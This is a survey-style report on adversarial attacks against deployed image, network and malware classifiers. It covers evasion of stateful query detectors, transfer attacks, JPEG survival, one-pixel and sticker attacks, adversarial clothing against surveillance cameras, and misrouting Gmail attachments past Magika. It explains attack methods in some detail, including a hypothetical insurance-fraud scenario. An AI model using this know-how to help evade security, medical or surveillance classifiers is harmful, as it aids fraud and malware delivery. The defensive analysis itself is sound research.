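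A defender could respond by treating more queries as similar, but many harmless queries are similar too. Successive frames from a security camera, for example, may differ by only a few pixels. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera frames. With its standard settings, Blacklight had average false-positive rates of 31% and 42% on two data sets, mostly because of the camera frames. When tuned to raise no false alarms, it caught only 67% and 54% of the attack queries.

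After finding a run of similar queries, their own detector also checks how the model's score for the original class changes from one query to the next. The scores drift during an attack because each query depends on earlier answers, whereas in camera footage they mostly vary without a trend. The detector caught practically all the attack queries, with false-positive rates of 0% and 6%, and needed 20 to 45 queries on average to recognize an attack. It also withstood the adaptive attack from 2023.

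It is too early to say that the defenders have won. The 2023 attack was a response to detectors that check only similarity, so it didn't test the second check. The 6% false-positive rate is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines the term in one place as the share of harmless queries that are flagged and in another as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. Under the first definition, a service with a million harmless queries a day could wrongly flag 60,000 of them, though a typical service probably receives fewer near-duplicates than this test contained.

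It is also unclear how many companies use such detectors. In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues left them out of their cost estimates and described them as something companies might adopt. Simpler monitoring may help, since Panebianco and colleagues note that a firewall can flag a sudden burst of queries even when the attack evades the similarity check.

A more basic limit is that this kind of detector needs a series of queries to examine. Lee and colleagues' second check starts only after 15 similar queries. The 2022 attack on Google's Cloud Vision that used 20 substitute models needed an average of 2.9 queries per image, far too few for such a detector.

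### Substitutes built on guesswork

An attacker who can't see the target model's outputs has to train a substitute on whatever data is available and guess which classes the target uses. Researchers have usually made this easy by training both models on the same data with the same classes. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) call this unrealistic in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. They give the example of a hospital model that estimates patients' pain from their facial expressions. Someone who wants to obtain drugs could collect photographs of faces, but wouldn't know the model's pain categories and couldn't test an attack in advance.

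Researchers trained pairs of models on four image collections and varied how many classes and training images each pair shared. They computed attacks on one model and tried them on the other, measuring success by how far the second model's accuracy fell. The table shows the correlation between success and each kind of overlap. A value near 1 means that success rose strongly with overlap, and a negative value means that it tended to fall as overlap increased.

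| Image collection | Shared classes | Shared training images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Attackers who knew more did better on only some of the datasets. On CIFAR-100, attacks tended to work better when the models had fewer classes in common. On Mini-ImageNet, an attack lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points when the models shared half their classes and three quarters of the images, a larger drop than in any neighbouring setting, including those with more overlap. Richards and colleagues say they can't yet explain these patterns.

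On the two larger collections, results also varied more between runs when the models had little in common. A failed attempt may alert the defender, so an attacker who has only one chance has to plan for a bad result even if the average is good.

Richards and colleagues partly solved this problem for the attacker by modifying the attack. At each step, the modified attack hides random sets of the substitute's classes and averages the results, so that it doesn't depend on any one class. Success then rose steadily with the amount of shared data, regardless of the overlap in classes, and the attacker could estimate a minimum success rate in advance. The modified attack needed 100 gradient computations per step instead of one.

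Adversarial training didn't reliably help the defender in this setting. When both sides used it and shared few classes, the target was up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than with ordinary training.

These experiments made the attack easier in two ways. Both models had the same architecture, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 30% of the range from black to white, which is easy to see. Even so, Wang and colleagues did well against commercial multimodal models using no queries and a limit on pixel changes about a fifth as large.

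The two papers measure success differently, but the quality of the substitutes could plausibly explain the contrast. Richards and colleagues trained small models on a few tens of thousands of images, while Wang and colleagues used large public models that can recognize a very wide range of things. Not knowing the target's data seems to matter much less when a good substitute is already public.

### Models that change after the attacker has studied them

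An attacker's knowledge of a model can also go out of date. Intrusion detectors, for example, need regular retraining because normal network traffic changes and attackers change their methods. elShehaby and Matrawy tested how retraining affects a perturbation attack. They built three detectors, retrained each daily, and gave the attacker complete knowledge of the first day's version. The table shows the detectors' accuracy under projected gradient descent.

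| Detector | No attack | Attack on the same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Support vector machine (a linear classifier) | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The retraining used ordinary traffic and no adversarial examples, so the defender got this protection from work many companies do anyway. elShehaby and Matrawy explain that a perturbation aligns with the weights of a particular model, and retraining changes those weights.

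The size of the recovery is surprising, because attacks often transfer well between image classifiers that different people trained separately. The data may partly explain this. It comes from a single 2018 collection whose creators staged different attacks on different days, so one day's retraining may have changed the model more than it would on a real network. The experiment also covered only three days and only detectors that the researchers had built themselves.

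Retraining does nothing against an attacker who makes blind changes, such as adding random padding to network packets, because these changes don't rely on knowledge of the model that could go out of date. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, such changes work inconsistently, and some make the malicious traffic easier to detect.

They are more sceptical of attacks that use a substitute model. One of the most realistic attacks they found assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data, which an outsider is unlikely to collect by listening to network traffic.

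### Public weights and shared base models

Keeping a model secret gives less protection if it is based on someone else's model. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, training them a little further on their own data. Only 24.3% used no third-party models. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and compute gradients on a model similar to the target without sending any queries.

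For example, one of the classifiers that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked was built on CLIP. The creators of LAION, a large public collection of images, had used that classifier to screen out sexual content. Richards and colleagues wanted to avoid unrealistic assumptions, but they still thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker would know the target's architecture, because so many developers start from the same few designs.

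The figure of 4.1% of systems open to white-box attack therefore probably understates how much attackers can find out. It is hard to say by how much, because a third-party model isn't necessarily public and the survey didn't measure how much fine-tuning had changed each model.

An attacker doesn't always need to identify the right base model, because the change can be computed on several public models at once, as Wang and colleagues did. If the insurer's classifier is a fine-tuned version of a public X-ray model, the clinic owner could use the few such models that exist to prepare the noise in private, then submit a single scan. That submission wouldn't exceed the insurer's query limits or set off its detectors, but the owner wouldn't know whether the noise had worked until the insurer decided on the claim.

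## Whether the change survives compression, file formats and cameras

The clinic owner computes noise as a list of small changes to the numbers a model reads, but can submit only an image file. The insurer's software opens the file, may shrink and compress the image, and then passes the pixel values to the classifier. An attacker who alters a physical object, such as a road sign or a shirt, has even less control over those numbers, because a camera produces them from whatever light reaches it.

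### From numbers to objects

In 2020, Pierazzi and colleagues set out this difference formally in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space contains real objects, such as files or network traffic, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers that a model works with. If z is an object and φ is the procedure that turns it into numbers, the classifier receives x = φ(z). The formula for a perturbation attack assumes that the attacker can replace x with x + d. A real attacker has to choose a transformation T of the object instead, and the classifier then receives

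φ(T(z)) = x + d + s,

where s is the side effects, meaning all the other numbers that change because the object changed. The attacker usually can't start from the ideal d and work backwards to T, because there may be no object whose numbers are exactly x + d.

Pierazzi and colleagues name four problem-space constraints on T:

- Available transformations: the attacker must be able to make the change at all.
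- Preserved semantics: the object must still do its job, as a piece of malware must still run.
- Plausibility: a person who inspects the object shouldn't find it odd.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must outlast whatever the system does to its inputs before the model reads them.

For a stored X-ray, the first three constraints barely limit the attacker, and only the fourth is a serious obstacle. The attacker can set any pixel to any whole brightness level from 0 to 255 without affecting its neighbours, the file still opens, and faint noise doesn't hide the lungs.

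Perturbations are much harder to apply to network traffic, because its features depend on one another. If the attacker's side of a connection has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and an average packet size of 500 bytes, a detector may use all three numbers as features. The gradient may point towards raising the average to 650 and leaving the other two unchanged, but no traffic has those three values. The attacker can pad every packet with 150 bytes, but that also raises the total to 6,500, which may make the connection look more suspicious than before. Shrinking the packets is harder still if they carry commands that the attacker needs.

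### What JPEG compression removes

JPEG, a very common format for photographs on the web, saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice. It splits a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each square as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a set number and rounds the result. The divisors are generally larger for finer patterns, and lower quality settings use larger ones.

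Suppose one pattern has a strength of 32 and a divisor of 10. JPEG rounds 3.2 to 3 and stores that, which becomes 30 when someone opens the file. If an attack raises the strength to 34, JPEG still stores 3 and the change vanishes. If the attack raises it to 36, JPEG stores 4, and the restored strength is 40. Rounding therefore erases some small changes and exaggerates others, which disturbs a perturbation that depends on thousands of small changes adding up.

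Panebianco and colleagues measured how much of an attack survives compression. They altered photographs of cats so that ResNet152V2, an image classifier that returned scores, would label them as dogs. They compared four methods: SimBA; SimBA-DCT, a variant that uses smooth wave patterns; the Square Attack; and ECLIPSE, their own method, which blurs gradients. Each method could change a pixel value by up to a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 levels. They then compressed 150 altered images per method.

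An image counted as having survived if its confidence score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.05. Only 1.33% of the SimBA-DCT images, 2% of the SimBA images, 15.33% of the Square Attack images and 18.67% of the ECLIPSE images survived.

Under a looser standard, a loss of less than 0.3, ECLIPSE's share rises to 89.33% and the Square Attack's to 26.67%. In their conclusion, Panebianco and colleagues present these figures as the rates of adversarial success after compression. That seems generous, because ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5. An image that then loses 0.29 has a score of about 0.21, and the classifier may well label it "cat" again. The median ECLIPSE image lost 0.15. The share that the classifier would still label "dog" is probably between 18.67% and 89.33%.

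For the other three methods, the median loss was 0.5, which would remove almost the entire score of an attack that had stopped just above 0.5.

Panebianco and colleagues think ECLIPSE and the Square Attack did better because their changes are coarser. ECLIPSE blurs each change across neighbouring pixels, and the Square Attack changes whole squares. When they removed the blur from ECLIPSE, its survival rate fell from 18.67% to 0.67%. But coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because SimBA-DCT also uses broad patterns, which JPEG preserves best, and it did worst of all.

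In this experiment, compression came after the attack was complete. If a service instead compresses every upload, the attacker's test queries pass through the same compression, so the attack keeps only changes that still work afterwards. Compression is a bigger problem for an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model, or who posts it on a website that recompresses it before it reaches the target. The clinic owner uses a substitute model and can't check the insurer's compression settings. The owner could compress the scan at several quality settings while computing the noise and keep only noise that works at all of them.

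The perturbed photographs that Wang, Ma and colleagues sent to commercial multimodal models often still worked after whatever resizing and conversion the providers apply. Attackers have to plan for compression, but those who do can often overcome it.

### Surviving, escaping detection and looking normal

Panebianco and colleagues also tested whether software or people could detect the altered images. They converted each image into its wave patterns and trained a simple classifier to separate altered images from originals. They also had 127 people rate pictures from 0 ("not altered") to 3 ("very much visible"). The detection figure in the table is the chance that the classifier gives a random altered image a higher score for alteration than a random original, so 50% is no better than guessing.

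| Attack | Survived JPEG | Lost less than 0.3 | Detection by software | Rated 0 or 1 by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 2.00% | 4.00% | 63% | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 4.67% | 73% | 82.34% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 26.67% | 96% | 8.94% |
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 89.33% | 50% | 62.55% |

Of the three older methods, JPEG most damaged the one that people noticed least. This is expected, since JPEG is designed to discard what people don't see. A change has to be strong or coarse to survive compression, which makes it more likely to be visible. The Square Attack survives fairly often, but more than half of the participants called its stripes and squares "very much visible". Its sharp edges also stand out in the wave patterns, and the detector caught 91% of its images.

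ECLIPSE does reasonably well on every measure, but it is still subject to the trade-off. More than half of the participants who compared ECLIPSE images with versions made without the blur found the perturbation more visible in the blurred ones. ECLIPSE is also slow, with a median of 8,125 queries per image, which would give a detector that stores past queries plenty of data.

The table also makes the attacks look better than it should, because Panebianco and colleagues made the survey pictures with a perturbation budget of 0.05, half of what they allowed in the compression test. The survey's 62.55% therefore applies to fainter perturbations than those that survived JPEG, and nobody measured how visible the stronger ones were.

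The survey was also strict in asking people to look for alterations. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher scores to every kind of picture, including the untouched ones. Someone glancing at a photograph for another reason would presumably notice less. A radiologist may notice more, because reading scans involves finding faint irregularities.

Not every attacker needs all three properties. The owner of an illegal stream doesn't care if viewers see odd squares, and evading a detector matters only if the service runs one. The clinic owner probably needs a change that survives compression and looks normal, the two properties that conflict most directly.

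### One-pixel attacks

The most extreme way to keep a change small is to alter a single pixel by any amount. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which covers 32 studies, the usual method is differential evolution, a search that needs only the model's scores. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's row and column, and its new red, green and blue values. The search goes as follows:

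1. Start with a random set of candidates and query the model with each.
2. Make a new candidate by taking one existing candidate and adding part of the difference between two others.
3. Keep the new candidate if it lowers the correct class's score more than the old one did.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

Morshed and colleagues report that early attacks succeeded on up to 68% of CIFAR-10 images but only about 16% of ImageNet images. Much of this difference is due to image size. One pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 by 32 pixels, but only about one fifty-thousandth of an image with 224 by 224 pixels.

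Ordinary preprocessing shrinks the change further. If the insurer's software reduces a 1,000-by-1,000 X-ray to 224 by 224 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 20 old ones. A pixel that the attacker altered by 200 levels then shifts its replacement by only about 10. The attacker can no longer make the change as strong as necessary, which is the only freedom this kind of attack allows.

A single bright pixel is also fairly easy to remove. In one study in the review, software that finds and repairs suspicious pixels stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. The review also reports that strong JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate to 12.5%. Its text identifies the attack as the fast gradient sign method, but its tables are less clear.

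In the most worrying result, changing one pixel made a breast cancer model miss dividing cells in 91% of attacks, and in the reported example its confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.10. The images were tissue patches only 64 pixels wide. The changed pixel in successful attacks was often yellow, white or black. A pathologist could see it at high magnification but might mistake it for a speck of dirt.

The review describes one physical test, on traffic signs, with a success rate of 25% at viewing angles up to 45 degrees. If a sign 75 centimetres wide fills a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, one pixel covers a patch about 2.3 centimetres across. As the camera moves, that patch spreads over two or four pixels or becomes only part of one.

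Morshed and colleagues warn that the success rates aren't comparable across studies, because the studies used different models and rules. Only 4 of the 32 studies used a wide variety of data, and almost none tested the newer image models behind today's multimodal systems. One-pixel attacks are good evidence of how close an image can be to a decision boundary, but they look weak as a practical method, because an attacker who can change one pixel of a file can usually change all of them.

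### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker who alters a road sign can't choose pixel values. The printer reproduces only some colours, sunlight and weather change how those colours look, and the camera in an approaching car records the sign from a different distance and angle in every frame.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, published by Eykholt and colleagues in 2018, is the best-known demonstration that a change can survive being captured by a camera. They put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier classify it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. The classifier made this mistake in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a moving car.

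The method, which others had introduced under the name expectation over transformation, is to optimize for many viewing conditions at once. With L as the loss for the class t that the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the d that minimizes

average over views v of L(v(x + m·d), t) + c·‖m·d‖ + P(d).

Here v is one way of seeing the sign, such as from 10 metres away, slightly from the left and in shade. The mask m is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, c sets how much the size of the change counts, and P is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. Each step of the search has three parts:

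1. Draw a random batch of views, either by photographing the sign under different conditions or by simulating them.
2. Compute the gradient for each view.
3. Move d in the direction that helps on average.

Averaging cancels details that help from one angle and hurt from another, leaving a bold pattern that works moderately well from almost everywhere. Such a pattern is easier to notice, so Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers resemble graffiti, which they assumed drivers would ignore. Averaging also can't restore detail that the camera never records, which is why RAND's printed patterns failed at a distance.

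People who cite the 2018 result often overlook that the researchers had trained the classifier themselves, knew all its weights, and gave it pictures already cropped to the sign. A car first has to find the sign in a full camera image, using a model that the attacker hasn't seen.

In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso and colleagues (2026) argue for more research on how cameras' built-in software could defend against printed patches.

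### Cars that remember signs

Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested attacks from the academic literature on the sign-recognition systems of cars that people can buy. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, was the first large-scale measurement of this kind. One existing attack worked 100% of the time against one function of certain systems, but this didn't carry over to other systems and functions. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than the literature had suggested.

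They identify one likely reason, which is that many commercial systems keep a recognized sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position. Fooling the model for most of the approach is then not enough to hide a sign, because a single correct reading puts the sign into memory.

Suppose a car reads a sign in N frames, and an attack succeeds in each frame independently with probability p. An attack that hides the sign must succeed in every frame, which has probability pᴺ, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With ten frames, a hiding attack that works in 84.8% of frames, the rate from the 2018 road test, would succeed on 19% of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign in 10% of frames would succeed on 65%.

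These figures, like RAND's estimate for video, are calculated as if frames were independent, which makes the hiding attack look less effective than it is. They are also based on the car storing a sign after one reading. A manufacturer may require several matching readings, which would make it harder to create a false sign. The direction of the effect is still clear. Most papers report a success rate per frame, which is a poor guide to what a driver would see on the dashboard.

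Because cars remember signs, making them detect a false one is the easier attack, but an attacker can do this most simply with an ordinary sign, such as one that says 45 to make cars see a speed limit of 45.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Ningfei Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested well-known attacks for hiding stop signs on a complete self-driving system, rather than on sign recognition alone. None of the attacks tested made the car break a traffic rule.

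They found two flaws in how researchers had designed these attacks. The first was that earlier attacks were trained on a mix of sign sizes that didn't match what a car's camera records as the car approaches. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at a steady speed the sign appears small for most of the approach.

The second flaw was that the designs left out braking distance. At 25 miles per hour, a car that slows gently, at 3.4 m/s², needs about 18 metres to stop. If it recognizes the sign at 30 metres, it can stop comfortably, and any later errors by the model may not matter. An attacker should therefore concentrate on the distances at which the car decides whether to brake, and can ignore the last few metres, where the sign is large and hard to hide.

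When the researchers designed an attack around these facts, the rate of traffic violations rose by around 70%. The earlier attacks failed because they targeted only the model, and attackers can correct this by learning more about the car's behaviour, so those failures don't show that cars are safe from altered signs. A real attacker would still have to find out how the car behaves, which its maker doesn't publish.

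### Clothing that hides people

An attack is harder to make work on a shirt than on a sign because a shirt folds and moves with the wearer. The target is usually an object detector, a model that draws a box around each person or car in a picture and gives each box a confidence score. The system ignores boxes that score below a set threshold, so the attacker only has to get the score below that threshold.

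In 2019, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium made a printed cardboard sign that hid its holder from YOLO, a popular detector. The design spread on social media and probably encouraged companies to sell shirts with similar prints. According to Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras*, the Leuven group had tested it only on a flat, static surface.

*Adversarial T-shirt* (2020) addressed the movement of wearers, which earlier work had commonly neglected. The researchers modelled how cloth wrinkles and included those distortions in the optimization. An early version of the paper reported success rates of up to 79% in digital tests and 63% in physical ones against an older version of YOLO, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers fool person-detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt*.

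Viewing angle was the next obstacle. Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* that printed patches could become catastrophically less effective when the camera moved to one side. *Physically Realizable Natural Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors* (2023) described existing designs as either limited to certain angles or very conspicuous, which is again the trade-off between survival and visibility. That paper optimized its pattern on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person.

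Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, optimized over whole video sequences. They report that printed garments reliably suppressed detection in indoor and outdoor recordings. However, the researchers chose the setting for these recordings, while a person in the street can't choose the camera.

Simulations can also mislead researchers. A researcher at Two Six Technologies, a US contractor, tried to hide people from a detector with squares of duct tape in seven colours, using a script to place the squares on pictures of bodies. *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap* lists this as one of two unsuccessful approaches that came before a method that worked.

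### Project noRecognition

The largest recent attempt is noRecognition, which security researcher Bill Swearingen presented in Las Vegas in August 2026. He ran 31.7 million digital tests to find patterns that confuse several models at once, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). Swearingen says he has beaten every model he tested, and that the remaining problem is finding one pattern that works against many.

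The patterns mostly consist of repeating tiles, so some complete part of the design faces the camera however the tailor cuts the cloth. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the internet to stop camera makers from training on them.

The test set contains 11 models. Price, in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year*, describes them as having the same architectures as models inside Clearview AI's face recognition, Axon's body cameras and Palantir's systems. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, writes instead that they include the software behind such products. The difference matters because two models with the same architecture can have different weights, so an attack that succeeds on one would still have to transfer to the other.

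One of the 11 models does seem to come from a deployed surveillance camera. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post about the project, says that it was taken from the camera's firmware. In simulations with clothing that covered the whole body, the patterns hid the wearer from this model in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%), compared with 90% for a standard public version of the same design. If these figures are right, the success rate was about 28 percentage points lower against the camera's model, even before the patterns were printed.

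According to the blog post, the project also compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, because any large garment hides part of the body. If the black garment defeats the detector in 10% of tests and the patterned one does so in 65%, the pattern itself accounts for only 55 percentage points.

The first street results were for a 2009 Toyota Yaris. Cluley reports that Swearingen wrapped the car in one of his patterns and drove it past a live camera from Flock, which sells licence plate readers to US police departments. The camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge.

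Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), published about two weeks later, reports less favorably on a test on a Yaris with the video channel Donut Media. It isn't clear whether this was a separate test. Without a wrap, the camera detected the vehicle with more than 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera doesn't save photographs when its confidence is below 75%, so the pattern had to lower the score by at least about 15 points.

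The camera still detected the car when only its body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows as well. Carscoops calls the result "wildly impractical" because the driver can't see out of the side windows and people would notice the car at once.

Paganini's *Project noRecognition* (2026) likewise describes promising results but significant gaps between simulation and real-world use. The security technologist Bruce Schneier is more sceptical about this kind of clothing in general. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), he worries that it is "mostly security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing.

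The Yaris test doesn't fully meet that demand. Covering the windows made room for more of the pattern but also hid a feature that helps make a car recognizable. Carscoops mentions no run with a plain wrap over the same surfaces, which would be the equivalent of the black garment in the simulations. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the pattern produced by 31.7 million tests and how much came from covering the glass.

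## Whether fooling the model defeats the system: the Gmail case

A classifier's wrong answer helps an attacker only if the rest of the system acts on it. For example, a car that keeps a record of road signs can still show the right speed limit even when its model misclassifies a sign in most video frames.

Systems can also fail when the model is right. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the software that shrinks pictures before a model classifies them. The attacker uploads a large picture that turns into a different one when shrunk. The model labels the small picture correctly, but that label is wrong for the original. In another of their examples, researchers made real self-driving cars stop for a flat image of a person. The cars responded as their developers intended, since stopping for anything shaped like a human is usually sensible.

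Most experiments test only the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that researchers usually call a network robust if it correctly classifies a certain share of altered test inputs, and that it is unclear how this standard applies to real deployments.

### Facebook's four layers

Facebook's defence against spam shows how much can surround a model. Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic image with a link that people will click on. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the post has to get through four layers:

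1. Automation: is a script or bot making the post? This layer blocks rapid series of automated queries, which many black-box attacks rely on.
2. Access: did the account obtain its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave like an ordinary user's? One spam post earns very little, so a spammer has to post a lot, and that looks unusual.
4. Application: does the post contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

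The deep networks that researchers usually attack operate mainly in the fourth layer. In the slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues add that few events reach that layer.

A spammer also learns little from a failed attempt, because Facebook doesn't reveal which layer caught the post. One layer may find an account suspicious, and another may then reduce the number of posts the account can make. A separate step decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. The same post can therefore get different treatment each time, which would interfere with an attack that uses each response to locate a decision boundary.

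Some arithmetic shows what the layers do to a perturbation attack. If a spam post has a 50% chance of getting past each layer, independently of the others, it gets past all four about 6% of the time. A perfect perturbation, which always fools the content classifier, raises this only to 12.5%. (Facebook's layers share information, so the real chances aren't independent.)

Unlike a spammer, a person who posts one banned picture from a genuine account does little that the first three layers are meant to detect, so the content classifier is the main obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most of the violations that reach the fourth layer to be small ones like this, committed by real users.

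Antivirus companies make a similar argument about layers. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos bet that the company would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale, and in a way that would force the attacker to rewrite the tool that produced the files. Battista Biggio, who researches adversarial machine learning, replied that his group had never thought of bypassing a real antivirus pipeline and had only wanted to show that some kinds of model were insecure. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, because Sophos was worried about attacks at scale and researchers tend to study subtle ones.

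Having several layers doesn't guarantee security, though. Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2020 malware contest in which the winning defence combined signatures, machine learning and a check for attackers probing it with queries. It stopped 77% of the malware submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector, including the winning defence, by embedding the malware in other programs, a method that required no gradients.

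### How Gmail sorts attachments

In Gmail, one layer decides which scanner examines a file, so a mistake there can make the next layer useless. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed study of a perturbation attack on this kind of system. Most of the researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and several had developed the model under attack.

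Bursztein, in *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, says that Gmail scans more than 300 billion attachments a week and has only milliseconds for each. As Nasr and colleagues describe it, the process has three steps:

1. A fast scan looks for signatures of known malware.
2. A router identifies the type of file, such as a PDF or a Windows program.
3. A scanner that specializes in that type looks for subtler signs of malware.

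Routing saves work because the specialized scanners need too much computing power to run on every file. It has to rely on a file's contents because a sender can give the file any name.

Magika is a small neural network that Google developed for the second step and released to the public. According to *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), it reads 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and picks the most likely of 113 file types. The researchers trained it on 24 million files and tested it on 1.2 million others. Its average score on F1, a measure that combines missed files and false alarms, was 99%.

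Older tools use handwritten rules, which can break easily. One widely used tool, for example, recognized a line of JavaScript only when there were no spaces around the equals sign. Gmail added Magika to its existing tools, and Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that, as a result, several million more files a day reach scanners for Microsoft Office malware.

Fooling the router is easier than fooling a specialized scanner. The scanner looks for malicious behaviour, so the attacker has to disguise that behaviour without disabling it. The router only identifies a file's type. Its developers also didn't design it to resist attack, and it ignores most of a long file.

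Misrouting files could have a large effect on the whole system. Suppose the PDF scanner catches 95 of every 100 malicious PDFs, while the scanner for Windows programs would catch only 5 of those PDFs. An attacker who can misroute 90 of the 100 to the Windows scanner gets about 86 through, compared with 5 if the router works, even though neither scanner has become worse. These numbers are invented, and Gmail may send a file to more than one scanner, but the example shows why a router doesn't add protection the way another independent layer would.

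Human review can depend on a model in the same way. The insurer in the earlier example might use a classifier to decide which scans a radiologist sees. If the clinic owner fools that classifier, the altered scan never reaches the radiologist, however skilled they are.

### Public weights and a few changed bytes

Fratantonio and colleagues had warned about this attack in 2024. They wrote that because Magika is open source, attackers might add small perturbations to a file to make Magika misidentify it, although doing this automatically without breaking the file might be difficult.

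Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail ran the version of Magika that Google had published. They sent several files through Gmail and found that its classifier behaved like the public version. An outsider could therefore have downloaded the weights of a production security model and run a white-box attack, although few companies knowingly give outsiders that much access.

The test used 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types. The attack was a version of greedy coordinate search that changes existing bytes without adding any. Nasr and colleagues first ignored whether the altered files would still open. Changing fewer than three bytes made Magika misidentify more than half of the files, and changing five raised that to 90%.

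Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, so five bytes are about 0.3% of its input. Nasr and colleagues consider this proportion in line with perturbation attacks in other fields. The attack looks more extreme than it is if the five bytes are compared with the whole file, which may be several megabytes long.

Most of these files were probably harmless. They came from Magika's own test data, and when Fratantonio and colleagues took files from VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, they excluded any that an antivirus engine had flagged. This matters little for the result, because the router identifies file types, and the same weakness should apply to a malicious file of the same type.

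Keeping the files usable was the harder part. Most formats contain some bytes that can change without affecting what the file does, and Nasr and colleagues limited the attack to those. They tested seven common formats, including PDFs, Word documents and Linux programs. With changes of up to 13 bytes, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, and with more bytes it always succeeded. Office files needed the most changes. They checked that the malicious functions still worked in the files from their Gmail experiment, but didn't test every format exhaustively.

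So the difficulty Fratantonio and colleagues expected turned out to be modest. Nasr and colleagues found that files in most common binary formats can contain more than 1,000 suitable bytes near the start, many times the number the attack needed.

For the same reason, an attacker doesn't need to stop at 13 bytes. Nasr and colleagues count bytes to show how fragile the model is and to compare defences, but a real attacker would care more about the 100% success rate with no byte limit.

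### One PDF sent through Gmail

All of these figures are for Magika, not Gmail. To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues took one malicious PDF from VirusTotal, perturbed it, and sent it from one of their accounts to another, and Gmail delivered it. They had permission from the Gmail team, and no other user received the file.

To get this far, the researchers had to do more than fool Magika. Gmail also checks file extensions such as ".pdf". It blocks any attachment ending in ".exe" and appears to send any ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, whatever type Magika assigns, so the researchers had to remove the extension. They also altered the PDF to fool traditional file-type tools, and they had chosen one that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that Gmail's signature check wouldn't stop it.

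Without an extension, a file may not open when the recipient clicks on it. This one opened in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that can identify a file from its contents. Windows normally relies on the extension, so a Windows user would have to add it back or choose a program. Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker could persuade the victim to do this, but acknowledge that some people may be less likely to open such a file. An attacker targeting ordinary office workers would lose some of them at this step.

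A more serious problem is that Nasr and colleagues don't report sending the original PDF without its extension and seeing Gmail block it. One caption states that without the changes, Gmail would have sent the file to the correct scanner and detected it, but the PDF scanner might have missed it anyway.

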